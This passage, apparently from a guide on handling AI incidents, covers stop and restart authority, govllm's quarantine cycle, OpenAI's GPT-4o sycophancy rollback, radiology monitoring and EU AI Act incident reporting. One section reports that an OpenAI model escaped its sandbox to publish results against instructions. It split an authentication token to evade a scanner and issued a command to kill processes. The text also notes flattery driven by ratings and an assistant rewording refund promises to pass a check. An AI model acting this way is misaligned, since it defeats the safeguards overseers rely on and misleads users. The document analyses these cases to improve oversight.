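| Withdrawal | Minutes to switch off, months to replace | Everything the system did | Staff and customers turn to alternatives that may be worse | Anyone on duty for a temporary stop, the head of the business for a permanent one |

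The bank can combine these responses, as it did on Tuesday when it used human review to gain time and a rollback to remove the cause. Retraining would have been expensive and would not have helped, since the model had not caused the problem. Human review is a common first step (TRACE also sends high-risk decisions to people when its risk score reaches 1), but it works only while the staff can keep up.

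More people should have the power to stop a system than to restart it. An unnecessary one-hour pause is annoying but easy to end. An engineer who has to wake a director at 3 a.m. for permission to stop a system may wait until morning. Restarting calls for more care, and the person who wrote the repair should not be the only one to approve it.

Organisations divide this authority in different ways. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits decisions to release a model but is too slow for an emergency stop. For agents that office workers build themselves, Levy and Berger propose that a failed check on an unimportant agent should lead only to a notice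 to its owner. If the agent supports recurring work, the failure should be reported to an administrator and may lead to restrictions on the agent's use until it is ready again.

### govllm's quarantine cycle

The govllm framework turns some of these decisions into a fixed cycle with four zones. A new model starts in the test zone, where it answers a synthetic set of questions. If it reaches the minimum scores, it waits for a person to approve it. In production, the judges keep scoring its replies. If a score drops below the operator's threshold, the software moves the model to quarantine, suspending it until a diagnostic evaluation. Requiring a person's approval only for admission is sensible, because the software can then remove a model at any hour.

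Dussert has built the cycle but has not validated its drift detection on production data, so nobody yet knows how many quarantined models would really have got worse, or how many bad ones would have stayed in service. The cycle also depends on its judges, the best of which agreed with the expected answers only 69% of the time. If a change in a judge lowered every model's score, the software could suspend all of them on the same day. Staff should therefore suspect the judge first when all the scores drop together, and the bank needs to decide in advance what customers get if no model is left. Because the chat interface triggers the scoring, requests that reach a model by another route would leave no scores and could never lead to a quarantine.

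A model that has recovered raises a further question, which is how soon it should get traffic again. One of govllm's optional routing rules takes the trend into account:

routing score = α × current score + (1 − α) × change in score

where α is between 0 and 1 and the change covers the last few evaluations. Suppose α is 0.5. A model that has just climbed from 0.30 to 0.70 gets 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55. Another that has stayed at 0.95 throughout gets 0.475, so the bank's customers would go to the model that had recently failed. Dussert has not compared this rule with simpler ones on live data either. A bank that wants to use trends would do better to treat a falling score as a reason for inspection than to reward a rising one.

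### A rollback and a pause at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2. The update had done well in standard pre-release tests, and users in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update because the other results were favourable. It finished the rollout on April 25. By April 27, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

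The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them, so the trial and the training reward were both liable to miss flattery. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when other test results are good.

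The 2026 pause involved an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's account of July 20, 2026, tests before internal release had missed two kinds of behaviour. In one case, the company told the model to post its results from a programming benchmark only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness in its isolated environment, found one, and published the result.

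In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it recognised an authentication token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. The scanner missed this because it looked only for complete tokens. The model described its plan to get around the scanner in both its messages and its written reasoning, so a monitor that read the whole session could have caught it.

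OpenAI noticed these failures because it had limited and monitored the model's use. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity. In the several weeks after access returned, it saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

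This is a full cycle from alarm to return, but the evidence for the repair is limited. OpenAI published no detection rates and did not say how often the monitor paused harmless work, only that the first version was deliberately cautious and needed tuning. The model also did not always repeat its misconduct in the replay, so a run without alarms may reflect luck. The severity ratings may understate the risk if they were based on outcomes alone. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no damage because it timed out.

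The pause could not undo what the model had already published. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but other participants had seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the method during an evaluation by another company. The repair also did not protect every setting, since the breach at Hugging Face happened in the same month.

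### Monitoring programmes in hospitals

Radiology departments have published more detailed records of what their alarms led to. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself and runs more than 10,000 times a week in total. Until the team began monitoring the algorithms much more closely in spring 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists waiting for them.

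| What the monitoring showed | What staff found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres fell to zero | Someone had changed the scans' descriptions, so the software no longer recognised them | Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team had updated the routing rules |
| Weekly runs of a prostate algorithm fell to zero | Changes in the technical architecture had cut off its images | The team withdrew it, because another model was already available |
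| Use of a body-composition algorithm jumped | A new user was opening the wrong results | The team explained the mistake and improved its training material |
| An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often | Some images from a new type of scanner were too large | The team excluded those images and developed a new model |

Counting how often an algorithm runs is about the simplest measure possible, but an accuracy chart would have missed the first two problems because an algorithm produces no errors when it doesn't run.

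The artery algorithm's failures took longer to diagnose. Specialists reported them one at a time, and each case looked different. The monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it included earlier, better months. At the annual review, the team compared the settings of successful and failed scans and found that failures were concentrated among images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

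Specialists needed a median of 19 minutes to finish an outline that the algorithm had started, and 44 minutes without it. The software often ran for more than an hour on oversized images before failing, so a specialist who waited for the result lost more time than the algorithm could have saved. Excluding these images ended the wait. Cook and colleagues do not report how much the failure rate fell afterwards or whether patients benefited. The four findings cover whether algorithms ran and who used them, but not whether their outputs were right.

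*Cross-Check QA* (2023) evaluated an alarm for individual patients' scans. Between March 2020 and September 2022, a US health system used Aidoc's AI alongside radiologists on 111,674 urgent CT scans. Software emailed the quality team if the AI rated a serious finding as highly probable, the radiologist's report was negative, and the radiologist had not opened the AI's result. This happened 46 times, or about once every three weeks. In 26 cases (57%) the radiologist had missed a diagnosis, and in 85% of these the hospital documented the correction within 24 hours. Requiring all three conditions kept the number of alarms low and their precision high, but the alarm cannot find diagnoses that both the radiologist and the AI missed, or those where the radiologist looked at a correct AI result and rejected it.

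The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a larger programme, Assess-AI, which compares AI results with radiologists' reports across many hospitals. The conditions it covers include brain haemorrhages, blood clots in the lungs and fractures of the neck. Hospitals send the AI's results and the reports, without patients' names. Because the reports are free text, ACR uses commercial language models to extract the findings. It then shows each hospital how often the AI and the radiologists agree and how that compares with other hospitals.

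When the AI's result disagrees with the report, a reviewer at the hospital can open both alongside the scan and decide which was right. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, give the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers agreement. Staff could find the cause by filtering the results by scanner and software version, then contact the supplier and, if necessary, pause the AI or return to an earlier version. They recommend that a committee of radiologists, compliance officers, quality staff and IT specialists oversee such decisions. In its 2026 guidance, the ACR also asks hospitals to define stop rules for their AI tools.

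Coombs and colleagues describe scenarios but report no measured outcomes, so it is unknown how often or how quickly Assess-AI leads to a repair. Its central measure, agreement between the AI and the radiologist's report, can mislead if the radiologist accepts the AI's mistake, or if a language model misreads the report and records a false disagreement. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, 2025) tested nine language models on finding brain haemorrhages in the reports of 29,766 head scans. The two best, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, reached an AUC of 0.78. Assess-AI may do better with its own models and prompts, but hospital staff should read the report themselves before concluding that the AI was wrong.

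The comparison also depends on radiologists continuing to read the scans. Some hospitals may let AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this would also end the usual audits of discrepancies and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal.

### New tests, the safety case and misleading repairs

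Each confirmed failure can become a test for the next release. Suppose the bank's staff confirm 85 broken promises from the Tuesday. They remove personal details and keep the customer's question, the state of the account and the rule that the reply broke. The engineers can use 60 cases while they work on the repair, and a colleague should withhold the other 25 until the retest. Otherwise the new instructions may fit the known examples but fail on similar ones. OpenAI reports that improving its models on tests built from real incidents also led to safer behaviour in use, although it gives no figures. The bank still needs to include a random sample of ordinary chats in its tests, because past incidents cover only the faults that somebody noticed.

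Findings from live use should also change the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its safety case, the bank might claim that the assistant promises refunds in at most 0.5% of chats. It cites a test before release and the weekly failure rate as evidence, and assumes that staff test every change to the instructions before it goes live. On Tuesday the rate reached 1.1%, and the investigation showed that nobody had tested Monday's edit. Besides adding the 85 new cases to the evidence, the bank therefore has to mark the claim as unsupported until it has evidence that the repaired version meets the 0.5% limit, and change its release process so that no edit goes live untested.

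Repairs can break other behaviour. If the bank told its assistant never to discuss refunds, failures might drop from 40 a day to 5, but hundreds of customers would no longer learn how to apply for a refund. Similarly, Dussert's worked examples made one judge model much better on one criterion but worse on others. The bank should therefore run its whole test set after each repair, not only the tests for the fault it fixed.

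A repair can also improve the measure without improving the system. If the refund check searches for certain phrases, an assistant can still promise a refund and pass by writing "you will have your money back by Friday". Excluding difficult cases can have the same effect, though less obviously. Suppose an algorithm receives 100 scans, 10 of them oversized, and fails on eight of the oversized scans and one of the others, a failure rate of 9%. If the hospital excludes the oversized scans, the algorithm fails on one scan in 90, or 1.1%, but the number of patients with a usable result drops from 91 to 89. The exclusion may still be worthwhile, as it was at Mayo Clinic because of the long waits, but the hospital should keep counting the excluded scans.

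For the same reason, the bank should watch at least one measure that its repair did not target. After the refund fault, it could track what share of refund questions the assistant answers, and it could have employees label a random sample of chats without using the check.

### Reporting serious incidents under Article 73

Some failures have to go to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

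- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or probably did. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

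The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it starts when the rules for those systems do, which for the bank's loan model is now December 2, 2027. The duty would not cover the chat assistant's refund promises. If the bank discovered on March 3, 2028 that its loan model had been refusing applicants because of their ethnic origin, it would have until March 18 at the latest to report this, because such refusals are likely to breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

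Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, but until the provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A bank that overwrote the faulty model with a retrained one might destroy evidence. If the bank keeps the faulty version and its records, it can stop using that version at once and still let others examine it.

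Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act to report serious incidents to the AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the Act and applies alongside its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Staff who handle an incident may therefore have to classify it separately under each framework.

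Incident reports cannot replace monitoring, because somebody has to recognise an incident before reporting it. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays*, such reports are probably insufficient on their own, because few people report problems with medical devices.

### When the supplier controls the model

The bank can rewrite its assistant's instructions, but it cannot inspect the supplier's language model for faults or retrain it. Hospitals that buy AI are in the same position. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists legal requirements for manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but largely standards and guidelines for hospitals.

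A buyer can still change what surrounds the model. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals test a purchased model on their own patients and adjust its thresholds if necessary. Where the product supports it and the law permits it, they can also calibrate the model, which means converting its outputs so that they match local results. Suppose the bank had bought its loan model, and among applicants with an estimate of 0.20 only 10% defaulted. A simple correction is

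ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + c

where p is the supplier's estimate, p′ is the corrected one and c is a constant. Here c = −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81, and an estimate of 0.50 becomes 0.31, just above the bank's refusal threshold of 0.30. The correction works only if the model overestimates by a similar amount at other levels, which the bank can check on past loans. It cannot help if the model ranks applicants wrongly. The bank should also ask its lawyers before changing a purchased high-risk system, because under Article 25 of the AI Act a company that substantially modifies one takes on the provider's duties.

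For other faults, the bank depends on the supplier. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it has reason to think normal use of the system puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. For lesser faults, how much help the bank gets depends on its contract. Coombs and colleagues advise hospitals to require notice of significant changes from suppliers and to keep a version history. The bank should also ask for a contact who answers at night and for access to the previous version for some months after each update. Without that access, it cannot roll back a change in the supplier's model, and its quickest remedy may be to switch to a second supplier whose model it has already tested.

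When the supplier says it has fixed a fault, the bank can replay the failed chats and run its own tests. This can confirm that the replies have improved on those cases, but not what the supplier changed or whether its explanation is correct. Levy and Berger's auditor labels such claims "not externally verifiable" and lists the evidence that would settle them. The bank could use the same label in its incident record and ask the supplier for that evidence before restoring the assistant's full permissions.
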